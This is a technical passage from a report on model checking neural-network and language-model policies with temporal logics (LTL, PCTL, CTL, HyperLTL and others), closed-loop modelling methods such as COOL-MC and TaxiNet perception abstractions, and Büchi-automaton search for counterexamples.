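Suppose the toy's network, after its bad first step, is good at each step with probability 0.9, independently of the past. The earlier deadline requirement was never to go five good steps in a row without raising the rate. The toy violates it within seven steps exactly when the six steps after the first are all good, which has probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If the probability of a good step is 0.5 instead, the probability of a violation is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. An operator who tolerates a 2% chance of violation would accept the controller in the second network and reject it in the first. But the two systems have the same traces, so any LTL formula that holds for one also holds for the other.

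One remedy is to put a bound on the probability that a trace satisfies an LTL formula. Another is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which the bound is itself an operator and can nest:

P≥0.99 [F P<0.001 [F≤10 collision]].

This means that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches a state from which the probability of a collision within ten steps is below 0.001.

Probabilities can also reverse a verdict. If the network is good with probability 0.9 at each step, bad steps recur forever with probability 1. The condition F G good therefore has probability 0, so the toy satisfies its keep-raising requirement with probability 1, even though one of its lassos violates that requirement. Over an endless run, the toy also violates the deadline version with probability 1, because six good steps in a row will eventually occur.

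These results are only as reliable as the figure of 0.9. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) name two ways a probability bound typically fails: nobody has calibrated the model against measured behaviour, or the exact calculation is too large and someone replaces it with simulation without saying so. Both problems matter for the probabilistic models of policies and environments in the next section.

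### Possibility and choice

People often want a guarantee that something remains possible, for example that an operator can still stop the robot. The LTL formula G F stop does not express this, because it requires the robot to stop again and again. Computation tree logic (CTL) puts A ("on every continuation") or E ("on some continuation") before each temporal operator. The CTL formula AG EF stop means that from every reachable state, some continuation leads to a stop.

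The toy example satisfies AG EF up because, from any state, the network can turn bad and then good again, after which the controller will raise the rate. If we replace the network with one that stays good forever once it is good, we only remove traces, so every LTL formula that held before still holds. But AG EF up now fails, because after its first *hold* the controller never raises the rate again. Therefore, no LTL formula can be equivalent to AG EF up.

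CTL cannot express the LTL stability requirement F G p, so it is not an extension of LTL. CTL* contains both logics, and checking it is no harder than checking LTL in the worst case.

E requires only that some continuation exist, whoever brings it about. In the toy example, only the network makes free choices, so EF up describes what the network might do. An operator with a stop button needs a different guarantee, that pressing it works whatever the environment does. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express this kind of requirement because its formulas can state that a group has a strategy that forces an outcome. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using ATL to check whether a given number of fake accounts can force a result on a platform, and list its complexity as doubly exponential.

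Neural networks make branching-time checks harder still. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved that for agents controlled by ReLU networks, whose neurons output max(0, x), even reachability is undecidable. Reachability asks whether the system can ever get into a given kind of state. Checking a bounded fragment of CTL is decidable, though its worst-case complexity is still very high, and they recommend it for finding bugs that appear within a few steps.

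### Unbounded data

Suppose a language-model agent should close every file it opens. The formula G(open → F close) is too weak to require this. An agent that opens a.txt, opens b.txt and then closes only b.txt satisfies it, because a *close* follows each *open*. With a fixed list of files, an engineer can give each file its own propositions and write one formula per file. This does not work for an agent that creates files as it runs, because a finite LTL formula cannot name every file it might create.

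First-order LTL has variables that range over objects:

G ∀x (open(x) → F close(x)).

The drawback is that no procedure can even list all the valid formulas of this logic, so researchers look for weaker fragments. *Temporal logic with predicate abstraction* presents one in which a constant can refer to different objects at different times. Checking one recorded session is much easier, since a program only has to keep a list of the files currently open.

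### Comparing two executions

A policy that reads camera images should not change its decision because a few pixels change. This requirement is also called robustness, but it differs from STL's robustness value. LTL can express only one of the requirement's two versions.

In the local version, someone fixes a reference input x₀, runs the network on it once and notes the label c. The requirement is

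G(‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε → label = c),

where x is the current input. Since x₀, ε and c are constants, "the input is within ε of x₀" and "the label is c" are ordinary atomic propositions. The formula is an invariant under an input condition, and a one-step verifier can check it.

The global version requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label. A system meets this requirement if its only trace is one where the network labels an image "stop sign", and so does a system whose only trace is one where the network labels another image, within ε of the first, "speed limit". A system with both traces violates it. An LTL formula that held on each trace would also hold on the system with both, so no LTL formula expresses the requirement.

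HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced for computer security, gives traces names and quantifies over them:

∀π ∀π′ G(‖x_π − x_π′‖ ≤ ε → label_π = label_π′).

In the original logic, every proposition belongs to a single trace. That is enough for inputs made of bits, because a formula can compare them bit by bit. For real-valued inputs, the formula above needs an extension of the logic that allows atomic statements about two traces at once.

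The global version is too strong if taken literally. We can turn any black-and-white image into any other by flipping one pixel at a time, so if a single flip never changed the label, all images would have the same label. A usable requirement has to leave out inputs near a decision boundary, or limit how much the network's scores may change.

Individual fairness divides in the same way. For one fixed applicant who gets decision c, "the same applicant with a different sex also gets c" is an LTL invariant. For all pairs of applicants who differ only in sex, the requirement compares two traces:

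∀π ∀π′ G(others_π = others_π′ → decision_π = decision_π′),

where *others* stands for all the remaining attributes. Unlike global robustness, this doesn't force every answer to be the same, since a network can satisfy it by ignoring the applicant's sex. (It may still use attributes that correlate with sex, such as occupation.) Clarkson and colleagues give a security policy of almost the same form, called observational determinism. If two runs start with the same public inputs, their public outputs must agree throughout, so that the outputs can't reveal a secret. In the fairness requirement, the applicant's sex plays the part of the secret.

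When all the quantifiers are ∀, the property can still be expressed in LTL. An engineer can run two copies of the system side by side and treat the pair as one system, whose traces contain both inputs and both outputs. The comparison is then an ordinary invariant of the pair. Showing the two inputs to a single copy one after the other works only if the system has no memory. The toy reads its own previous action, so its second answer may depend on its first.

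If a formula doesn't mix ∀ and ∃, the memory needed to check it grows only logarithmically with the number of states. Clarkson and colleagues' prototype scaled exponentially with the size of the program, and they called it impractical for real programs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) cites AutoHyper, a newer tool.

### Two logics made for neural networks

In *Verifying ReLU Neural Networks from a Model Checking Perspective*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2020) considered true-or-false variables too coarse for the numerical processing inside a network. Their ReLU temporal logic (ReTL) extends LTL with quantifiers, numerical vectors and comparisons between vectors. It also has a term for the result of passing a vector through the next k layers.

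Liu and colleagues' algorithm handles formulas with up to two alternating blocks of quantifiers, such as "there is an x such that for all y". This covers local robustness, the set of reachable outputs and bounds on the outputs. With two particular distance measures, it also covers limits on how fast the output changes as the input changes. The algorithm splits each ReLU into two cases, one where it outputs zero and one where it outputs its input unchanged, which leaves systems of linear inequalities. With n hidden neurons there can be 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Liu and colleagues prove that memory exponential in n is enough.

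*An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces BLTL, a logic for networks whose blocks of layers map strings of bits to strings of bits. BLTL extends LTL on finite traces, with the sequence of blocks as the trace, so X moves to the next block and F means "at this block or a later one". A formula can quantify over inputs and apply the network to two of them, so it can express fairness for all pairs of inputs without naming traces. The number of states in a formula's automaton can grow exponentially with the formula's length, so the tool builds only the parts it needs.

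Tao and colleagues use BLTL to construct networks rather than check existing ones. A solver finds input-output relations for each block that satisfy the formula, and training then fits the blocks to those relations. In the fairness experiments, they imposed the requirement only on sampled pairs. They took 200 or 1,000 people from a census dataset, changed each person's recorded sex or race, and required the same prediction of whether the person earns more than $50,000. On the test set, the share of people whose prediction stayed the same rose from 89–96% to 98–100%, while accuracy fell from 78–80% to 74–76%.

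That drop matters more than it seems to, because the published scores don't rule out that the new networks had moved towards always answering "no". A network that did so would be perfectly fair and about 75% accurate, since about three-quarters of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less.

For local robustness, Tao and colleagues built a separate network for each of 360 combinations of reference image, original network and permitted number of changed pixels. The share of altered images that received a different label fell by an average of 43%, 22% and 17% for the three original networks. These figures come from 100 sampled alterations per case, so they do not prove robustness.

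In both logics, the steps are layers within a single decision, so neither can express the toy example's keep-raising requirement, which concerns a sequence of decisions. Recurrent networks take steps in time, because they carry memory from one input to the next. *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking against Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Liang, Liu and colleagues, applies model checking to such networks.

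### Randomness and learning as objections to LTL

*Model checking deep neural networks* (2025), a review in *Frontiers in Computer Science*, argues that LTL and CTL may not be adequate for neural networks. Its reasons are that random initialisation and the difficulty of learning can make networks non-deterministic, that the relationships between neurons and layers are complex, and that networks keep adapting to new data.

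Random initialisation affects which network training produces, but once the weights are frozen, an ordinary feed-forward network always gives the same output for the same input. Some policies do make random choices in use, as language models do when they sample the next word. LTL can handle these choices, as it does the unpredictable network in the toy example, but it cannot express how likely each outcome is. PCTL can express these probabilities.

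Freezing the weights also removes the objection about adaptation. If a system learns in use, its weights become part of its state and the learning rule becomes part of its transition relation. Liu and colleagues describe modelling either the trained network or the learning algorithm, and expect the learning algorithm to be much harder to check. A requirement such as "never reduce the rate in a good network" doesn't have to change for a controller that updates its weights every night, but each update invalidates the previous proof.

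The complexity of a network's internals is a better reason to extend LTL. LTL has no arithmetic for relating one neuron's value to another's and no quantifiers over inputs, so ReTL and BLTL do add expressive power. But most requirements concern only what a system does, regardless of what happens inside the network. The review itself uses an LTL formula, G ¬(output = dangerous), as its example of a safety property for an image classifier.

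### Requirements without observable propositions

That formula is easy to write, but someone still has to decide which outputs are dangerous. Similarly, G ¬misleading is a well-formed formula for "the assistant never misleads a user", but it needs a rule that determines at each step whether *misleading* is true. A richer logic wouldn't provide that rule. Dantas and colleagues define an agent's safety property using propositions derived from its sequence of actions and states. That sequence doesn't record what a user came to believe.

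Kekatos and colleagues regard this as a limit of formal methods, citing Chan and colleagues' argument that a logically sound claim can still mislead because readers infer more from it than the premises support. Arithmetic claims are easier to check. Kekatos and colleagues report that VeriFin, a tool that checks financial claims against filed data with a constraint solver, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92.

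A team could train a classifier to supply the missing proposition, just as a pedestrian detector supplies the proposition that a pedestrian is present. The team would then need labelled examples to measure the classifier's errors, and people would have to agree on which answers are misleading. If they can't agree, the team can only check a narrower rule that an assistant can follow while still misleading people, for example that every figure in an answer appears in a document the answer cites.

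## Modelling the network together with its environment

A program can check a formula exhaustively only on a model of the closed loop. The model needs a set of states, the policy's choice in each state, the environment's possible responses, and labels that record which propositions hold in each state. The toy controller's six-state transition system has all of these.

A neural policy makes this harder. Its inputs are often real numbers, so the loop has infinitely many states, and its choices are not stored in a table. The four main ways to build a model differ in how much of the real system a proof about the model covers.

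### Running the policy in every state

The most direct construction needs an environment with finitely many states. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that runs the trained network in every state the loop can reach. The user describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each and, for every action, the probabilities of the next states. COOL-MC feeds the initial state to the network, takes the action it outputs and adds to the model only the states that this action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. Every state in the model then has exactly one action, so the environment's probabilities alone determine the next state, and the model checker Storm uses them to evaluate PCTL formulas.

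On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the sizes and times were as follows.

| Environment | States in the full model | States the policy reaches | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 s | about 0 s |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 s | about 0 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 min | 4 min |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 65 min | 5 min |
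| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 min | failed |

Holding the policy fixed makes the model much smaller in the taxi example, where the policy reaches only 3% of the states. In collision avoidance, the policy reaches nearly all the states, but holding it fixed still cuts the number of transitions between them from 119 million to 29 million on the smallest grid. Storm ran out of memory on the full model for that grid but could handle the reduced one.

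This construction works with any network architecture and leaves the trained network unchanged, because COOL-MC only has to run it. The construction can't handle real-valued states. The proof covers only the hand-written environment, and COOL-MC doesn't check that this environment matches the one in which the policy trained. The tool accepts PCTL, but the enumeration doesn't depend on the logic. If we drop the probabilities and keep the possible steps, we get an ordinary transition system on which LTL formulas can be evaluated.

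The user must also specify how to label each state with the propositions that hold in it. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), each state of the hospital model is just a number. COOL-MC looks up the patient observation behind that number and applies the user's rules to determine which propositions hold. If a rule is wrong, the proof can still be correct, but it will be about a different proposition from the one the user intended.

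Several policies can share one model if the state also records whose turn it is. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) did this for two policies playing a Pokémon battle. A full battle exceeded the 24-hour limit. An endgame, with 20 health points and one healing item left, had 6,720 states and took 401 seconds, whereas the model without fixed policies ran out of memory at 31.5 million states. If a policy chooses actions at random, this method always takes the most probable one, so the result applies to a slightly different policy.

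### Language models as the policy

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, put a language model in the network's place. An encoder I turns each state s into a prompt that gives the rules of the task, the current position and an instruction to answer with only the name of an action. The language model f answers, and a parser O converts the answer into an action, or into a default action if the answer is invalid. The policy is therefore

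π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

A verification result applies to the encoder, the model and the parser together, and rewording the prompt creates a new policy that must be checked again. The researchers also fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always got the same answer, and the result applies only to those seeds.

The policy must also be memoryless, meaning that its choice of action depends only on the current state. Most language-model agents keep a growing record of their session. Modelling such an agent this way would mean including that record in the state, so the number of states could grow with every step.

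The experiments used five small open language models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In the frozen lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes and moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. Under four of the models, the agent fell into the water with a probability of 96% to 98%, compared with 18% under a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Under the fifth, Mistral 7B, the agent never fell in and could reach only four states. Given where the holes are, this can only happen if the model answers "up" in every cell of the top row, so that the agent slides along that row and never reaches the goal. This policy satisfies the safety property but would fail the liveness property that the agent eventually gets there.

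These scores don't show how larger or newer models would perform. The method can be slow because it calls the model at least once for each state. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours on the 17 states of the lake, while the other four models took 14 seconds or less. On a small stock-market task, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the five-hour limit.

### Dividing a continuous space into boxes

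A pendulum's angle and speed are real numbers, so no program can visit every state. Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, divide the state space into small boxes of equal size and treat each box as one state. Their construction then fills in the rest of the model:

1. To choose the action for a box, it runs the network on five random points inside. If at least four give the same action, the whole box gets that action. Otherwise it samples again. If actions are real numbers, it takes the average.
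2. To find the next states, it calculates the smallest and largest values that each variable can have after one step from anywhere in the box. Every box that overlaps this range becomes a possible successor.
3. If a proposition is true in only part of a box, the model gets two copies of the box, one where the proposition is true and one where it is false, with the same predecessors and successors.

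The result is a finite transition system, and the model checker Spot can check any LTL formula on it.

| System | Formula | Boxes | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that has to climb a hill | F(position > 0.5) | 1.2 million | 2,691 s | proved |
| Pendulum | G(−π/2 < angle < π/2) | 728 | 5 s | proved |
| Pendulum | G(angle < 0 → F speed > 0) | 728 | 6 s | not proved |
| Cart with a rotating arm | G(all four variables stay between −2 and 2) | 1 million, then stopped | 2,731 s | proved for 24 steps |
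| Four cars in a row | G(no two cars collide) | 9,721 | 154 s | proved |

The four cars have seven state variables but need fewer boxes than the hill-climbing car, which has two. The number of boxes depends on how much of the space the loop visits and how fine the boxes are. The size of the network hardly affects the running time, because the method only samples the network's outputs. In a separate comparison, the hill-climbing task took 2,567 seconds with 16 neurons per layer and 2,574 seconds with 200.

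The main drawback is that the proof covers the extracted policy, a table of boxes and actions, and not the original network, which may output a different action at a point that nobody sampled. An engineer can deploy the table instead, and over 500 test runs its scores were close to the network's. The proof for the hill-climbing car also covers only cars that start in a single box, with positions from −0.5 to −0.4999.

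Other work tries to remove the mismatch. In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train the network on boxes from the start, so it has finitely many inputs and needs no extraction. MOSAIC, a tool described in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), keeps the original network and analyses it symbolically to build a finite model for checking safety over a limited number of steps. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-Wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues convert the network into a set of easily verified linear policies before training them.

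### Models that allow too much

The second pendulum formula failed because the model contained paths that the pendulum can't follow. When the range after one step overlaps only a corner of a box, the model still includes the whole box as a successor, along with every path that can follow from any point in it. A model that allows every real trace, and possibly some unreal ones, is called an *over-approximation*.

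We can make one from the toy example by deleting the previous action from the state, which leaves two states, bad and good. The controller still chooses *down* in a bad network, but in a good network it may choose either *up* or *hold*, because that choice depended on the previous action. All the traces of the toy example remain possible, along with new ones such as bad/down, good/up, good/up.

Now take three formulas:

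- The no-reduction requirement, G(good → ¬down), holds in the smaller model. It therefore holds for the toy, because a formula that is true on every trace of the model is true on every real trace among them.
- The formula G(up → X ¬up), which means that the controller never raises the rate twice in a row, holds for the toy. The smaller model violates it with the trace above. This counterexample is spurious.
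- The keep-raising requirement, F G good → G F up, fails in both. But a checker may print bad/down, good/hold, good/hold, …, which the toy cannot produce, since it always raises the rate if the network is good after a reduction. The verdict is correct for the toy although the trace is not.

So an LTL formula proved for an over-approximation also holds for the real system, but a counterexample may be a trace that the real system cannot produce. Checking whether it can is part of diagnosis.

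The rule doesn't extend to every CTL formula, because removing traces can make a true formula false, as in the earlier example of AG EF up.

COOL-MC can bound probabilities by over-approximating the policy's behaviour. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, COOL-MC then allows any action the policy would choose at any of the three. Storm can then calculate only the lowest and highest possible probabilities of running out of fuel, rather than a single value.

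A model can also leave out behaviour that the real system has, for example if its author forgot that the network can turn bad. Its counterexamples are still genuine if the behaviour it does include is real, but proving a property of the model doesn't prove it for the real system.

### Writing the loop as constraints

Akintunde and colleagues avoid both boxes and sampling by describing the network exactly with inequalities. Take a ReLU neuron with input x and output y = max(0, x), where x lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0. A helper variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, turns the maximum into four linear inequalities:

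y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = x, and the first then requires x to be at least 0. If δ is 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires x to be at most 0. Each neuron has its own δ, and everything else in a ReLU network is already linear.

The environment gets the same treatment. It must be piecewise linear, with a limited number of possible responses to each action. To check k steps, the method makes k copies of the network and the environment, connects them in sequence and adds the condition that the requirement fails. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are systems of linear inequalities where some variables must be whole numbers, then looks for values that satisfy everything. Any solution is a counterexample with exact numbers. If there is no solution, the requirement holds for k steps from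 every permitted starting state, even if there are infinitely many. (The tool whiRL, which checks Aurora's requirements, also uses constraints and comes up again with model checking.)

The accepted logic is a bounded form of CTL, with operators for "on some path, k steps from now" and "on every path, k steps from now". A bounded safety requirement uses only the second kind, so it is equivalent to an LTL formula built with X. The logic excludes liveness without a deadline because unbounded reachability is undecidable, as Akintunde and colleagues proved. Two real-valued state variables can store the whole tape of a Turing machine, so an algorithm that decided unbounded reachability would also solve the halting problem.

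The aviation example is VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the previous advice determines which network is used next. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, the solver found a violation at the third step. The system advises climbing every time, but the descent slows too late and the separation shrinks to 98 feet.

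This analysis is exact, but only for its model. A pilot told not to descend may accelerate at any rate between a quarter and a third of gravity. The model allows only three of these rates, so it omits the traces in which a pilot accelerates at any other, and a proof does not cover them.

### Learning an automaton from a recurrent network

A recurrent network's memory is a list of real numbers that forms part of the combined state of the network and its environment. This list may never repeat during a long run. Researchers can still encode a fixed number of steps as constraints. For longer runs, they can learn a finite automaton that responds to inputs as the network does.

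The standard method only requires running the network. A learning program feeds it input sequences and records the outputs. If two sequences have led to the same outputs on every continuation tried so far, the program treats them as one state. Once the program has built an automaton from these states, it compares the automaton with the network on further sequences. Any disagreement becomes a new example that forces the program to split a state, and the process repeats until the program finds no more disagreements.

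Suppose the toy controller's rules were hidden inside a recurrent neural network that receives only the network condition. The inputs bad, good, good produce *down*, *up*, *hold*. After either an *up* or a *hold*, the controller holds if the network is good and reduces the rate if it is bad. The learned automaton therefore needs only two memory states, one for "the last action was *down*" and one for everything else. To check a formula, we would still have to combine the automaton with a model of how the network condition can change.

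The review *Model checking deep neural networks* lists three works from 2021 and 2022 that learn automata from recurrent networks, by Khmelnitsky, Mayr and Muškardin with their respective colleagues. Two of them used artificial test material that is far simpler than a controller with camera or sensor inputs. One used randomly generated automata, and the other used the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small formal languages.

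The comparison is the weak point because it is only a test. If the hidden controller reduced the rate after a thousand consecutive good steps, sequences of a hundred steps would never reveal it. The learned automaton may lack some of the network's traces and contain others that the network cannot produce, so its proofs and counterexamples may not hold for the network. A finite counterexample is easy to check by feeding its inputs to the network. A proof about the automaton supports at best a statistical claim about the network. If 3,000 randomly chosen sequences show no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the automaton and the network disagree on fewer than 0.1% of sequences chosen in the same way. This bound is of little use if the dangerous sequences are rare.

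### Replacing the camera

None of these constructions works well for images. TaxiNet is a 24-layer network that Boeing uses in an experimental system for steering aircraft along a taxiway. It receives colour pictures of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the error in its heading. The controller and the aircraft's movement are simple enough to model. How the aircraft's position determines the picture is hard to model, because the picture also depends on light, weather and the camera, and nobody has an equation for that relationship.

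In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replace the camera and the network, TaxiNet, with a table of probabilities, so the model stays small however large the network is. They divided positions and headings into a few classes, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one class with another. Of the 7,035 images in heading class 0, it classified 4,748 correctly, 2,139 as class 1 and 148 as class 2. In the model, an aircraft in class 0 therefore gets a correct heading estimate with probability 0.675. The model checker PRISM then uses PCTL queries to calculate the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the centre line and the probability that it ever turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

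The calculated probability of leaving the taxiway depends on the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples of what the aircraft will see, and that these conditions don't change. Their confidence intervals account for the limited number of images but not for unrepresentative ones, so a probability calculated from daytime images is unreliable at dusk. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how much lighting can matter. For one combination of position and heading, TaxiNet gave the correct answer on 964 bright images and a particular wrong answer on 44. On dark images, it gave the correct answer 499 times and the same wrong answer 621 times.

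The model also draws each error independently of earlier ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues add a check that 82.1% of the images pass, and the system takes another picture whenever one fails. In the model, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. But the second picture comes a moment after the first, in the same light and from almost the same place, so it could easily fail for the same reason. If errors persist like this, the true risk may be much higher than the calculated one.

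Another approach replaces the camera with a learned image generator. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) joins such a generator to a controller for a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two that vary the image. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses taxiing as a test case, with learned models of the loop and runs of 320 steps (16 seconds). Proofs of this kind apply to the real system only if the learned model can produce everything a real camera might show.

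The last option is to leave perception out of the model. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), the model contains only the controller and the aircraft. The first check assumes perfect perception, to find faults that the network doesn't cause. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states to calculate the *weakest assumption*, which rules out exactly the sequences of the network's estimates that could lead to a violation. The requirement has to be a safety property, and it can come from an LTL formula.

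Suppose an aircraft can be at position −1, 0 or 1 across the taxiway. The controller moves it one place right if the network's estimate is −1, one place left if it is 1, and not at all if it is 0. Moving right from 1 or left from −1 takes the aircraft onto the grass. The weakest assumption that prevents this is that the network never outputs −1 at position 1 or 1 at position −1, and it permits all other errors. A network that always outputs 0 satisfies the assumption, because the aircraft then stays where it is.

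The whole system is safe if and only if the perception network satisfies the assumption. But Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies such an assumption in all light and weather, so they propose checking it while the aircraft moves. The assumption refers to the aircraft's true position, which can only be estimated from camera images during operation, so they also calculate a stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates. In the small example, if the aircraft sometimes fails to respond to steering, a monitor that uses only the estimates must reject −1 whenever the aircraft might be at position 1, even if it is actually somewhere else and the command would do no harm. The guarantee no longer depends on the network's accuracy, but it still depends on the model of the aircraft and on having a safe action to take when the monitor rejects an estimate.

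## How a model checker proves a formula or produces a counterexample

A *model checker* is a program that can decide whether any given LTL formula holds on a finite model of the closed loop. It searches for an infinite trace of the model that satisfies the negated formula. If it finds one, that trace is the counterexample, and if none exists, the formula holds. A model usually has infinitely many traces, so the program cannot check them one by one. The standard method, which goes back to Vardi and Wolper, reduces the problem to finding a cycle in a finite graph.

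### Translating the negated formula into a Büchi automaton

Take the toy controller's keep-raising requirement, F G good → G F up. An implication is false when its left side is true and its right side is false, so the negation is F G good ∧ ¬G F up. "Not infinitely often *up*" means "from some step on, never *up*", which gives F G good ∧ F G ¬up. Once both conditions have set in, they hold together for ever, so the negation simplifies to

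F G(good ∧ ¬up).

A trace violates the requirement if, from some step on, the network stays good and the controller never raises the rate.

The model checker translates this formula into a *Büchi automaton*, a finite machine that accepts or rejects infinite traces. It has a finite set Q of states, a set Q₀ ⊆ Q of initial states, a set A ⊆ Q of accepting states, and transitions that each carry a condition on the atomic propositions. At every step of the trace, the automaton takes a transition whose condition holds at that step. It may have several to choose from, or none. It accepts the trace if some sequence of choices passes through accepting states infinitely often. (An ordinary finite automaton accepts a word if it finishes in an accepting state, but an infinite trace has no finish.)

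Two states are enough for F G(good ∧ ¬up). The automaton starts in *waiting*, and only *committed* is accepting.

| From | Condition at this step | To |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | none | waiting |
| waiting | good and not *up* | committed |
| committed | good and not *up* | committed |

Moving to *committed* amounts to guessing that the network will stay good and the rate will never rise again. If the guess is wrong, the next bad step or *up* leaves the automaton without a transition, and that sequence of choices fails. The automaton accepts a trace exactly when some guess is right. No Büchi automaton with only one choice at each step accepts exactly these traces, so the guessing is unavoidable.

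For an arbitrary formula, each state of the automaton stands for a set of formulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The translation splits each of them into a part for the current step and a part for the next, using equivalences such as

φ U ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)).

The corresponding rules for the other two operators are F φ ≡ φ ∨ X F φ and G φ ≡ φ ∧ X G φ. In *waiting*, the rest of the trace must satisfy F G(good ∧ ¬up), so the automaton can either start on the G part now or leave the whole formula for the next step. In *committed*, the rest must satisfy G(good ∧ ¬up), so good ∧ ¬up must hold now and the same formula must hold at the next step. *Waiting* is not an accepting state because these rules alone would let the automaton postpone an F for ever without fulfilling it.

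### Searching the product for a cycle

The model checker now combines the automaton with the transition system. Each state of this *product* is a pair (s, q) of a system state and an automaton state. The product has a step from (s, q) to (s′, q′) if the system can go from s to s′ and the automaton has a transition from q to q′ whose condition holds in s. A path through the product therefore combines a trace of the system with one possible sequence of automaton states for that trace.

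The toy has six states, each written as the current network condition and the previous action, so the product has twelve pairs. Eight are reachable, and one of them, (good, hold) with *committed*, has a step back to itself. The shortest path there is:

| Step | System state | Action chosen now | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (bad, hold) | down | waiting |
| 1 | (good, down) | up | waiting |
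| 2 | (good, up) | hold | waiting |
| 3 and every later step | (good, hold) | hold | committed |

This cycle passes through an accepting state, so its trace satisfies the negated formula and is a counterexample to the keep-raising requirement. This counterexample is the lasso from the first section, with three states in the stem and one in the loop.

Because the product is finite, it is enough to look for reachable cycles through accepting pairs. A path that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must visit one of them twice, and the part of the path between those two visits is a cycle. Conversely, following a path to such a cycle and repeating the cycle forever gives a violating trace. This also proves the earlier claim that a finite system with a violating trace always has a violating lasso.

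A common algorithm uses two nested searches. The outer search visits all reachable pairs. Whenever it finishes exploring the pairs reachable from an accepting pair, an inner search checks whether a path leads back to that accepting pair.

If the search ends without finding a violating cycle, the formula holds for every infinite trace. For example, the search proves the toy's stability requirement, F G good → F G hold. A violating cycle would contain only good states, including at least one where the action is not *hold*, and the toy has no such cycle.

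Checking a safety property requires only part of this procedure. For example, the negation of the no-reduction requirement, G(good → ¬down), is F(good ∧ down). The automaton for this negation enters an accepting state as soon as the controller lowers the rate while the network is good, and it can stay there whatever happens next, so the search only has to determine whether that state is reachable.

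### The cost of the search

The nested search takes time proportional to the size of the product, which is at most the size of the model times the size of the automaton, so for a fixed formula the time is linear in the size of the model. However, the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. Suppose no session of a language-model agent may read all ten fields of a customer's record. The negation of this requirement is F r₁ ∧ F r₂ ∧ … ∧ F r₁₀, where rᵢ means that the agent reads field i. The automaton has to track which fields the agent has already read, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of fields.

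The overall problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. To save memory, a checker can follow one path through the product at a time, storing only the current pair and the accepting pair it is trying to revisit. This takes more time, and no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Marzari and colleagues warn that the product can be exponentially larger than the original system, which makes LTL checking intractable for policies with many inputs or long runs. That exponential factor comes from the formula, but most requirements in this report have automata with only a few states, so the size of the model is usually the bigger obstacle. A model with 30 true-or-false variables can have over a billion states, and one with real-valued variables has infinitely many.

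### Bounded model checking

*Bounded model checking* avoids building the product. It describes all runs of k steps by constraints and asks a solver for a run that violates the formula. Let I(s) mean that s is an initial state and T(s, s′) that the system can go from s to s′. For the keep-raising requirement, the solver looks for states s₀, …, s_k such that

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(s_{k−1}, s_k),

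and such that s_k has a step back to some earlier state s_l or to itself, with good ∧ ¬up true in all of s_l, …, s_k. The states from s_l to s_k form the loop.

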